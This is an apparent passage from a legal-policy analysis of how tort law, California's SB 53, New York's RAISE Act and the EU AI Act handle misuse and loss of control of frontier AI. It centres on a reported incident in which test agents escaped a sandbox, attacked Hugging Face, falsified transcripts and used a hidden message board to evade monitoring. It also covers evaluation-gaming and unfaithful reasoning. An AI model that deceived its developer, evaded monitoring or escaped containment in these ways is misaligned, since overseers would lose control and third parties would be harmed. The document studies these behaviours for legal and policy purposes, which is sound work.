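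Product liability claims face two obstacles whether or not anyone misused the model. Courts developed these rules for physical goods and have not settled whether they cover software, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed. The maker must also have put the product on the market. The model in the test escape was unreleased, so product liability may not apply to the developer that was testing it.

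### Strict liability and the model bills

Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the victim need not prove carelessness or a defect. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Abnormally dangerous activities are uncommon and can create large risks for others even when the people doing them are careful. Millions of people use AI agents, so their use is hard to call uncommon, but few companies train frontier models. People also disagree about whether care is enough to make AI safe. Bonta's complaint implies that better testing would have prevented the attack, which supports liability for negligence. The campaign groups claim that nobody can reliably control these systems. If that is true, the case for strict liability is much stronger.

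Strict liability can also cover misuse. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up an explosives storage site to hide their theft, and the Alaska Supreme Court still held the companies that kept the explosives there strictly liable. A commentary published by LawAI argues for strict liability at least where harm arises from "unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behavior". That rule would cover the test escape, but probably not the ordered break-in.

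The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted two bills for state legislatures to adopt, the Frontier AI Product Liability Act and a strict liability bill called the AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act (ARCH Act). *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises the ARCH Act.

| | ARCH Act | Frontier AI Product Liability Act |
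|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | At least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure, per event or over 12 months | Harm covered by the state's product liability law |
| Models covered | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and able to cause catastrophic harm | Models able to work in at least two cognitive domains and, without meaningful human control, to cause death, serious injury or major disruption |
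| Who pays | Frontier developers only | Developers, distributors and deployers whose conduct was a proximate cause |
| What the victim must prove | That the model caused the catastrophe | A defect, and that it caused the harm |
| Open or altered models | Developer liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after releasing the weights | Developer liable unless it proves that an unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |

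Both bills go further than AB 316, because they also stop a developer from defending itself by arguing that its model acted unexpectedly. The attack on Hugging Face would not meet the ARCH Act's thresholds, as far as is publicly known. Nor would any of the four example break-ins, unless the theft disrupted hospitals. The second bill would cover smaller harms and addresses both kinds of failure. To decide whether a model is defective, a court would consider whether a person had a "genuine capacity" to understand, direct and countermand it in time to prevent the harm, and whether safeguards against misuse could withstand foreseeable attempts to remove them. Agents that worked too fast for people to supervise would count against the developer.

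The product bill would also require developers to keep test results, activity logs and incident reports for six years, and it would allow courts to draw unfavourable conclusions if the records are missing. This would help victims and reduce the advantage companies gain by not keeping records. But the six years would run from a model's deployment or release, and the bill relies on existing product law, so the developer in the test escape could still argue that its unreleased model was never on the market.

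In the case of the man who strips a downloaded model of its safeguards and sets it loose, the product bill would make the developer liable if it should have known that releasing the weights would enable this. The objection is that an open-weight developer would pay for crimes committed by people it could neither identify nor stop. Supporters can reply that the developer chose to release the weights knowing it could not recall them.

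In his 2024 paper *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil also argues that courts should award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, after small incidents that could have been much worse. Suppose that for every 10,000 minor escapes, the same kind of carelessness causes one catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The developer would then owe $1 billion in punitive damages for each minor escape, so that it pays for the catastrophic risk while it still can. The logic is sound, but nobody has reliable figures for the calculation. The US Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a minor escape caused $10 million of damage, the punitive award would probably have to stay below $100 million.

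### Proposals to shield developers

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI policy writer Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, authorised and supervised by government, should certify developers that choose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models. They would know the required precautions in advance, instead of learning from a jury years later that they had taken too few. But certifiers that depend on developers for business may be tempted to set easy standards, and victims would go uncompensated if the customer who misused the model could not pay.

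Under Ball's shield, misclassifying an incident would be very expensive. A certified developer would be protected after the ordered break-in, but not after the test escape, which involved no customer. If an agent broke in during a lawful task and its user had ignored a warning, the developer would have every reason to call the incident "misuse". It would also allege misuse by the man who set an agent loose, even if the agent attacked targets he had never chosen and could no longer be stopped. A legislature that adopted the shield would have to say who bears the loss when an incident involves both misuse and loss of control.

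An Illinois bill, SB 3444, has attracted more hostility. The New American's *OpenAI Backs Bill Shielding AI Firms From Liability in Mass-harm Scenarios*, an openly critical article, says that the proposed Artificial Intelligence Safety Act is billed as a safety framework for frontier models but in practice protects large developers. The magazine argues that companies should be liable whenever a consumer product causes harm. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also opposed a liability exemption for AI companies. The Illinois bill would shield developers from liability for mass harm, whereas the ARCH Act would make them strictly liable for it. The best argument for a shield is that one enormous claim could destroy a company that had taken every reasonable precaution. But that argument supports a cap on damages, or a defence for careful developers, more than a general exemption.

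### Harm too large to pay for

Damages can deter a company only up to the value of what it owns. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of harm, it can pay at most a tenth, and it would pay no more if the harm were ten times larger. Strict liability makes a case easier to win but does not increase the amount the defendant can pay. Damages also cannot compensate people who have been killed.

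Insurance would help with smaller disasters. But the campaign groups' complaint cites a stock-market filing in which Anthropic warned that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to underwrite. The ARCH Act begins with a finding that frontier AI can cause harm too large for any victim or deployer to absorb or insure. Making the developer liable moves that loss to a richer company, which may still be unable to pay it.

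American law on nuclear power offers a partial model. Reactor operators must carry insurance and, after a serious accident, pay into a shared fund. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and federal law caps the operators' liability at about that amount. Operators also need a licence to run a reactor. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) draws on nuclear law, among other fields, to propose requiring AI developers to document their safety measures, because secrecy makes it hard to check their claims or establish liability.

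The court order California seeks does not depend on OpenAI's ability to pay. A judge could require stronger enclosures or constant monitoring before the next test, and punish the company for disobeying even if no model escaped. But the judge would first have to find that OpenAI had broken the law, and then define safe testing with hardly any precedent. The order would also bind only OpenAI.

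## California's SB 53 and the statutory definition of losing control

Unlike a court order against one company, a statute can bind every large developer in advance. California already had such a statute when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires developers to plan for dangers that include loss of control. State officials nevertheless concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in, mostly because of how the act defines its terms.

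### Three kinds of catastrophe

Most of the duties in SB 53 depend on the term "catastrophic risk". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the enacted text, and the codified definitions on Counsel Stack have the same wording. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things in that incident.

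One behavior the definition covers is giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This is nearly always misuse, because someone has to want the weapon. The definition excludes information publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A developer could rely on this exclusion if its model had only repeated a textbook, but probably not if the model had worked out why a user's experiments were failing.

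The next item is conduct "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. This can be misuse, as when someone tells an agent to rob banks and leaves it unsupervised, or loss of control, as when an agent robs a bank unasked during a lawful task.

Software has no guilty mind, and comparing the agent with a human criminal only partly solves this problem. Suppose an agent that runs a hospital's oxygen supply shuts it off to save money, and 60 patients die. A human who did the same might be a murderer or might have misread a gauge, so someone has to imagine that person's state of mind to make the comparison. The sensible approach is to ask what a person with the same information and goal would be guilty of. Cyberattacks need no such comparison, which avoids the problem of intent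 that makes OpenAI so hard to prosecute under the CFAA, but SB 53 does not define "cyberattack".

The condition about human oversight may also leave a gap. The GTG-1002 hackers sometimes reviewed hours of the model's work in a few minutes. If a court considered that meaningful supervision, a similar attack that caused $2 billion of damage would fall outside this category. It would also fall outside the others, because it would not involve a listed type of weapon and the model would be doing what its user wanted. Such an attack would then count as a catastrophic risk only if the hacker paid little attention to the model. The Legislature probably did not intend this, because its findings include AI-enabled hacking among the dangers and the Act requires courts to interpret it liberally. A court could reasonably hold that a few quick approvals are not meaningful supervision.

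The last possibility is that the model causes the disaster by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". This loss-of-control clause does not require the model to do anything that resembles a crime.

The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm caused by a model together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as lost property. The requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" may matter more than any of these exclusions. An agent that stole $10 million from each of 150 companies would pass the threshold only if all the thefts counted as one incident. The draft ARCH Act would instead add up a model's harm over 12 months.

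### Whose control counts

SB 53 defines neither "control" nor "user". Read literally, the word "or" means a model meets the clause if it evades the control of either its developer or its user. That is much broader than Bengio and colleagues' definition, which requires a model to be outside anyone's control.

Developers and users often want different things from a model. Suppose an employee of a water company tells an agent to put a dangerous amount of chlorine in the supply, and the agent refuses. The agent has prevented misuse, as its developer trained it to, but it has defied its user. The clause does not apply because no disaster follows, and in most such cases the high threshold for harm will keep courts from having to decide whether defying a user counts as a loss of control.

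A grid operator might order an agent to cut power to one district to save the rest of the network, and the whole grid might fail because the agent refuses, on the grounds that the district has a hospital. If the agent refuses openly and lets the operator switch it off, it seems better not to call this evading the user's control, even though the agent disobeyed a lawful order. "Evading" suggests slipping away from someone, and this reading separates a model that declines an order from one that resists correction. A disaster caused by a badly judged refusal is closer to a malfunction than to an escape.

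When a model obeys a malicious user, the user has control, and the developer may have it too, as Anthropic did when it closed the GTG-1002 accounts. In that case the model has evaded nobody's control, even if the user deceived it into breaking the developer's rules. If a thief copies the weights and runs the model himself, the developer can no longer stop it, but the developer lost control through the theft rather than through evasion by the model. It is also unclear whether a thief counts as a "user". The developer of an open-weight model has already given up control to everyone who downloads it, so the model can evade only the user's control.

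The rest of the statute does not settle the matter. One incident-reporting provision refers to "loss of control of a frontier model" without saying who must have lost it, and another covers only models that deceive their developers. A court could infer from these differences that the Legislature chose each phrase deliberately, or that it paid little attention to the wording.

In practice, companies decide much of the answer, because each one chooses how to assess catastrophic risks from its own models. A developer could treat control as its own ability to shut a model down and never test whether customers can stop an agent working for them. The definition also does not cover passive loss of control through growing reliance on AI, which involves no model evading people's control and no single incident.

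A clearer clause would refer to authorised people's ability to correct or stop a model. It would also specify whose instruction prevails when the developer and the user disagree, which is harder to draft. Giving the developer priority makes sense for a hacking tool but less sense for an agent that runs a hospital, where staff may need to overrule a distant developer.

### What developers have to do

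SB 53 imposes duties on developers, not users. A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The man in the fourth break-in, who downloads a model and strips out its safeguards, is neither, because he did not use that much computation himself.

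SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it at least once a year. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. It must also address internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. SB 53 covers an unreleased model that escapes from a test if the model is large enough. This is an important advantage over product liability, which may not cover a model that nobody has put on the market.

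The Act does not specify how good the precautions must be. A company that promises to inspect its test enclosures every week but does so once a month has broken the law, while a company that promised no inspections has not. This gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. The Act also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith, but vague statements are seldom false.

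A large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, and of how far outsiders took part in them, before or when it releases a new frontier model. OpenAI says it never intended to release the internal model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so this duty would not have applied to that model. Large developers must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out that a developer can limit what the state learns by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

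Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The 15-day report must include only the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use. The report is exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2027 Cal OES will publish an anonymized annual summary. SB 53 does not require the developer to tell the victim. Even if the Medicare break-in had been reportable, the law would have required OpenAI to tell California but not the Australian government.

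The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty covers missing or inadequate documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the company's own framework. The Act sets no separate penalty for causing a catastrophe. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that hides an incident breaches its duty without risking this fine.

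The Act's protection for whistleblowers may bring more problems to light than its fines. A developer may not retaliate against employees who work on these risks for reporting, with reasonable cause, a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a responsible superior. An engineer who saw that the weekly inspections had stopped could therefore report it before anything escaped.

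### Was the Hugging Face break-in reportable?

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and the attack does not qualify as any of the first three because it did not cause injury or damage on the required scale.

| Reportable incident | The Hugging Face break-in |
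|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or removing them, resulting in death or bodily injury | No known injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage, as far as is publicly known |
| Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
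| A frontier model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

LawAI reads the second kind as requiring the full 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. One could argue that a catastrophic risk has materialised even when the harm is smaller than feared, but almost any cyberattack by an agent would then be reportable, which the Legislature is unlikely to have intended.

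The state's best argument falls under the fourth kind, because it requires no injury. The falsified transcripts and the unsanctioned message board could both count as using deception to subvert OpenAI's monitoring. But the statute excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and the agents were in an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Act expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

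The exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior", which means deceiving the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. Similarly, a driving test is not designed to elicit bribery, although a candidate may offer the examiner money during it. OpenAI could reply that a test that rewards getting past security naturally elicits tricks against every kind of control, including OpenAI's own monitoring. That argument is not absurd, but if courts accepted it, developers would have to report very little of what happened during hacking tests, when an escape is most likely.

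The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. It could point to the hundreds of agents that joined the attack. OpenAI could answer that agents trying to find out how a puzzle was scored were not close to killing 50 people. LawAI thinks developers cannot judge this with confidence. They make the judgement privately, and a company in doubt has an obvious reason to decide that it does not have to report.

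The incident must also involve a *frontier* model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. LawAI notes that public data does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the breach passed that threshold, so it might matter which model falsified the transcripts.

Snow gave his view before METR published its findings about the transcripts and the message board later that month. A court could also read the statute differently if the attorney general sued. The argument that OpenAI had to report is reasonable, but a company could read the same text in good faith and conclude that it did not have to report. The Medicare break-in is an easier case. It was probably not reportable, because nothing made public about it suggests an injury or that the agent deceived OpenAI.

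The categories treat misuse and loss of control differently once somebody is hurt. Suppose that in each of the four example break-ins, a frontier model also disables a hospital's records, and this injures one patient. The developer would have to report the test escape as a loss of control that caused bodily injury. It would not have to report the ordered break-in, because the user had control throughout and one injury is far from a catastrophe. Even if the ordered break-in seriously injured 60 people, the developer would have to report it only if nobody meaningfully supervised the agent.

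The duty to report the break-in that no one asked for would depend on whether an agent is out of control when its user could have stopped it but did not notice what it was doing. In the case of the man who set an agent loose, the developer that published the model would have to report the incident if it discovered what had happened. The patient suffers the same injury in all four cases, but the state may hear of only one or two of them.

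### Proposals to lower the threshold

LawAI recommends replacing most of these tests with observable events. Developers would have to report four kinds of event, whether or not harm resulted: a model circumventing its developer's controls, a model carrying out an autonomous cyberattack, unauthorised access to unreleased weights, and disruption of critical infrastructure. They would also have to report any death, serious injury or substantial property damage to which a model materially contributed within one of the catastrophic-risk categories. The Hugging Face attack would clearly be reportable under these rules.

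The phrase "its developer's controls" would also make the developer's control the one that counts, at least for reporting. A model that refused its user's order would not have circumvented anything the developer put in place. A closely supervised campaign like GTG-1002's might still go unreported if it caused no serious harm, because it is unclear whether an attack is autonomous when people approve its main steps.

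Several of the other amendments deal with ways a developer could avoid reporting. The duty would apply to all of a frontier developer's models, including those trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, because LawAI expects smaller models to overtake today's best ones soon. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they could not avoid reporting by failing to look for them. Near misses would become reportable, along with anything else the developer believed to be material to public safety, public health or national security.

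LawAI also proposes giving Cal OES power to investigate. SB 53 does not currently let the office demand a technical inquiry or a follow-up report. Under the proposal, the office could compel records and testimony, have outside experts examine systems, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence for five years. The office could also confidentially warn other developers about a weakness they share and add new kinds of reportable incident by regulation.

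The strongest reason for keeping the threshold high is that an emergency agency can handle only a limited number of reports. If most of the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI has admitted were trivial, staff could spend their time reading about incidents such as an agent opening the wrong folder and miss a serious one. Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Deaths and large losses are also easier for outsiders to verify than a failure of controls. A company that expects a lawsuit may describe each incident so cautiously that the state learns little from the report, and detailed reports about security flaws would help hackers if they leaked.

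These are good reasons to keep reports short and secure, but they do not justify waiting for somebody to die before requiring one. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before lawmakers choose stronger rules. A California State Assembly committee analysis says the reporting system should ensure that the state tracks "severe or high-risk events". An escape that harms nobody may reveal a lot about risk, but the state will learn little from it if only harmful incidents must be reported. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) therefore defines incidents to include events that could have caused harm.

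California could require a brief notice of every unauthorised entry into someone else's computer, and a full investigation only where the notice gave reason for concern. This would produce more paperwork than the present law, but companies that run hacking tests already keep logs of what their agents do. A failure to send the notice would be easy to prove, because the proof would not depend on an estimate of catastrophic risk.

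The politics have moved in this direction. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom's September order asked state agencies how to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agencies' November recommendations include wider incident reporting. OpenAI also asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* reports that the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could defeat other organisations' security. Such monitoring would help to prevent another Hugging Face attack, but the state would not learn what developers found through monitoring alone.

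### New York's two versions

Before SB 53 became law, New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a different definition. The governor then negotiated changes, and the final version closely follows California's.

The June text, in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage, that a developer's model caused or materially enabled in one of two ways. The first was the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second was conduct by a model, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human committed it. Soliciting or aiding such a crime also counted.

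This clause covered far more crimes than California's short list, including arson and many frauds. It also made a model's lack of a mind a more serious problem, because it expressly selected crimes by the state of mind they require. There was no separate category for evading control, so if a model escaped and caused a disaster through conduct that would not be a crime if a person did it, the disaster would not have counted as a critical harm.

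The June bill had a special rule for misuse. Harm inflicted by an intervening human counted as the developer's only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable design, security or safety measures could have prevented or reduced the harm. Negligence law treats another person's intervening crime similarly. SB 53 has no equivalent rule, and its test is only whether the developer's activity would "materially contribute" to the harm.

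The bill was also much better suited to reporting an escape. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a developer would have had to disclose certain events if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. These included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", a critical failure of controls, the theft or escape of weights, and unauthorised use of a model. The event did not have to injure anyone or involve deception by the model. OpenAI could still have disputed that the risk had increased, but its agents had left a contained environment and attacked a third party, so the state would have had a stronger case than under SB 53.

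The governor signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and the amendment that replaced its text on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, which the New York State Senate published in January 2026, repeated California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident almost word for word. It removed the original Act's clause on intervening humans and its broad list of reportable events.

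| | SB 53 | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casualties needed | More than 50 | At least 100 | More than 50 |
| Autonomous crimes | Cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft | Any penal-law crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Same as SB 53 |
| Evading control | Separate category | No separate category | Same as SB 53 |
| Reportable without injury or catastrophe | Deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Unrequested autonomous behaviour, failed controls, stolen or escaped weights or unauthorised use, if it shows increased risk | Same as SB 53 |
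| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

New York's law kept some advantages. The 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, which makes it harder to delay a report by prolonging the investigation. The maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the risks. They must also file a disclosure statement and help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the registration portal is already open and that the state's attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November.

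New York's shorter deadline matters only if an incident is reportable, and under the amended definitions New York would have the same trouble with the Hugging Face attack as California. It might have more, because RAISE applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If a model escaped from a test in another state, the developer could argue that the model never operated in New York, though that argument would be weaker if the model had broken into a computer there.

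RAISE also leaves a developer free to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" may be responsible for a harm. A developer might call its model's unexpected behaviour such a "factor". This provision only keeps RAISE itself from blocking the argument and does not create a defence. California's AB 316, by contrast, bars a defendant in a civil suit from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

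### Illinois and outside audits

Illinois has adopted a similar law, SB 315, which adds audits of developers. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that it will start in 2027. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors but does not require them to hire an auditor. The final RAISE Act also omits audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

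The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why an audit might need the force of law. OpenAI voluntarily admitted METR and another research group, Redwood Research, so it could negotiate the terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards had been. They learned a great deal about the agents but could not establish what the company had known and when, which is the evidence a prosecutor or a victim would most want.

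Auditors with a legal right to the records could ask about May. They could also work before an incident, when no one has a reason to report anything and the state would otherwise depend on the company's own summaries. But an audit can be no stricter than the standard it applies. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its published framework, a company with a vague framework will pass easily. An auditor that the developer selects and pays may also be reluctant to report problems. And an audit could miss the problem of control if the framework covers only whether the developer can stop its model, not whether the hospital using it can.

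## The EU AI Act and loss of control as a systemic risk

California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face attack to them, but OpenAI did report it to the European Union. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some kinds of misuse outright, while requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control. These developers must also report serious incidents, but the limits of that duty are unclear, and OpenAI did not report an earlier incident at the software registry RubyGems.

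### Bans, oversight and duties for developers

Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI outright. For example, nobody may sell or use a system that scores people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, or one that builds a facial-recognition database by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. An amendment that came into force in the summer of 2026, the first major one according to Faegre Drinker (2026), extended the list to AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. The new bans were due to apply from 2 December 2026.

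A ban works here because a company can decide not to make or use such a system. A ban alone would do little to prevent loss of control, because hardly anyone chooses it and developers would still not know what precautions to take.

Article 5 does not cover all misuse. It does not ban hacking, which is a matter for national criminal law. The Act's duties on users also generally exclude purely personal use, so police would still need criminal law to act against someone who makes abuse images at home. Some of the bans apply even without bad intentions. The ban on manipulative techniques, for example, covers a system that seriously distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, even if nobody designed it to do so.

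Article 14 covers human control over high-risk systems in everyday use, such as those that sort emergency patients or screen job applicants. Their makers must design them so that the people in charge can understand the output, override it, stop the system, and remain aware of their tendency to trust it too much. This addresses some of the passive loss of control that SB 53 leaves out, and it lets hospital staff overrule the system without asking the developer. But an agent that collects hospital waiting times from public websites would probably not be a high-risk system, so Article 14 would not help with the break-in that no one asked for. The duty does not apply yet, because the amendment postponed the high-risk rules until at least December 2027.

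Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A provider is, roughly, a developer that puts a model on the EU market. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread widely. These providers must test their models, including by attacking them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against hacking and theft. Developers that release a model under an open licence are not exempt, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains.

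The experts who wrote the EU's main guidance on these duties assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be subject to them. In a statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models might pass the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ training operations within a few years, and they urged the European Commission, the EU's executive, to update the threshold.

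### How loss of control entered the law

The idea of loss of control comes from Recital 110, one of the introductory paragraphs that explain the Act's purpose, and does not appear in Article 55. Recitals help courts interpret a law but impose no duties. Recital 110 mentions both intentional misuse and unintended problems in keeping a model aligned with what people want, as well as models that copy themselves or train other models.

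The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues), which the Commission published in July 2025, contains more detailed instructions. The Code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. They must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

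These risks can overlap. Cyber offence includes a break-in ordered by a criminal, but an agent can also attack a company without being asked. According to Tech Policy Press, experts saw the Hugging Face attack as an example of both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. A developer that has signed the Code must assess both risks, so it gains little by arguing that an incident fits only one category. Under Dean Ball's proposed liability shield, however, the developer's liability could depend on the category.

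The Code distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it can do) from its propensities (what it tends to do). Propensities matter much more for loss of control than for misuse, where a criminal supplies the bad intention and capabilities matter most. One such propensity is deception, which the Code's glossary defines as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. This includes detecting an evaluation and deliberately doing badly in it. The Code also mentions unfaithful reasoning, where the steps a model writes down do not reflect how it reached its answer. Both make any other dangerous propensities harder to discover.

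### One model from training to release

Suppose a developer that has signed the Code is training a new model to work as an agent. The developer needs a written framework for managing systemic risk, which it must approve within four weeks of telling the Commission that the model qualifies and at least two weeks before release. During training, it runs quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as each time it has used a set amount of computation.

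Before release, the developer must carry out a full assessment, which includes identifying the risks and writing scenarios for each. A cyber offence scenario might involve a thief who orders the agent to steal patient files, while a loss of control scenario might involve an agent that encounters a blocked website and uses a stranger's password to get in. The developer then studies past incidents, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a grade such as "moderate".

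To test for misuse, the developer's staff try to use the model as a criminal would. They ask it to break into a practice network, try to get around its refusals, and perhaps retrain it to see whether that removes its safeguards. They may also run an uplift study, which compares what people can do with and without the model. If skilled testers with plenty of time cannot get the model to do something dangerous, an ordinary criminal probably can't either.

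Testers for loss of control should not ask the agent to cause harm. They could give it an innocent task, put an obstacle in its way, leave a password within its reach, and see what it does. A good result is harder to interpret than in a misuse test, since the agent may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Testers can read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, but this may not reflect how it actually reached its decision. The Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. After release, the developer must normally also give independent evaluators access to the chain of thought and to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

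A test for misuse can lead to loss of control, as OpenAI's hacking test did. Signatories cannot avoid such tests, because they have to compare the model's risk with its safeguards in place to its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. They should therefore treat the test as dangerous and the enclosure it runs in as one of the model's safeguards.

Next, the developer decides whether each risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. A tier might be the ability to break into a well-defended company without human help. The developer may also consider the model's propensities, but the tiers cannot be defined by propensities alone. This is sensible while tests of propensities are unreliable, because good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of safety than a real inability to escape.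 The developer must also leave a safety margin in case the tests understated the model's abilities or its safeguards fail.

If a risk is unacceptable, the developer may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk and repeated the assessment. The right remedy depends on the risk. Restricting access to vetted customers makes misuse harder but does nothing about a model that escapes from the developer's own test network, where closer monitoring and stronger containment would help more. The Code also lists recalling a model as a remedy, but nobody can recall public weights, so the developer of an open-weight model has to anticipate people like the man who strips out the safeguards and sets an agent loose.

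By the time of release, the developer must normally give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report justifying its decision. The report includes at least five random samples from each relevant test. For the most capable models, the developer usually has to update it every six months.

The main weakness of this process is that developers set their own tiers and may set them leniently. SB 53 has a similar weakness, because it enforces whatever a company has promised. But the Code requires state-of-the-art methods and a detailed justification, and the AI Office can compare one company's tiers with its competitors'.

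### The definition of a serious incident

Article 55 requires providers to report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. According to DLA Piper (2025), an incident counts as serious under the Act if something goes wrong with an AI system and this causes one of several listed harms, even indirectly. This definition refers to systems, but Article 55 regulates models. A model is the trained core, while a system is the product built around it, such as a chatbot or browser assistant. A developer could argue that its model caused harm without any "system" being involved, but this would rarely work for an agent, which needs both a model and tools to act.

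The list of harms is a bigger problem. It does not include cyberattacks, although the Code sets a deadline for reporting them.

| Result of the incident | In the Act's definition? | Code's deadline for a first report |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out | No | 5 days |
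| Death | Yes | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | Yes | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. The developer then has to update its report every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days after that.

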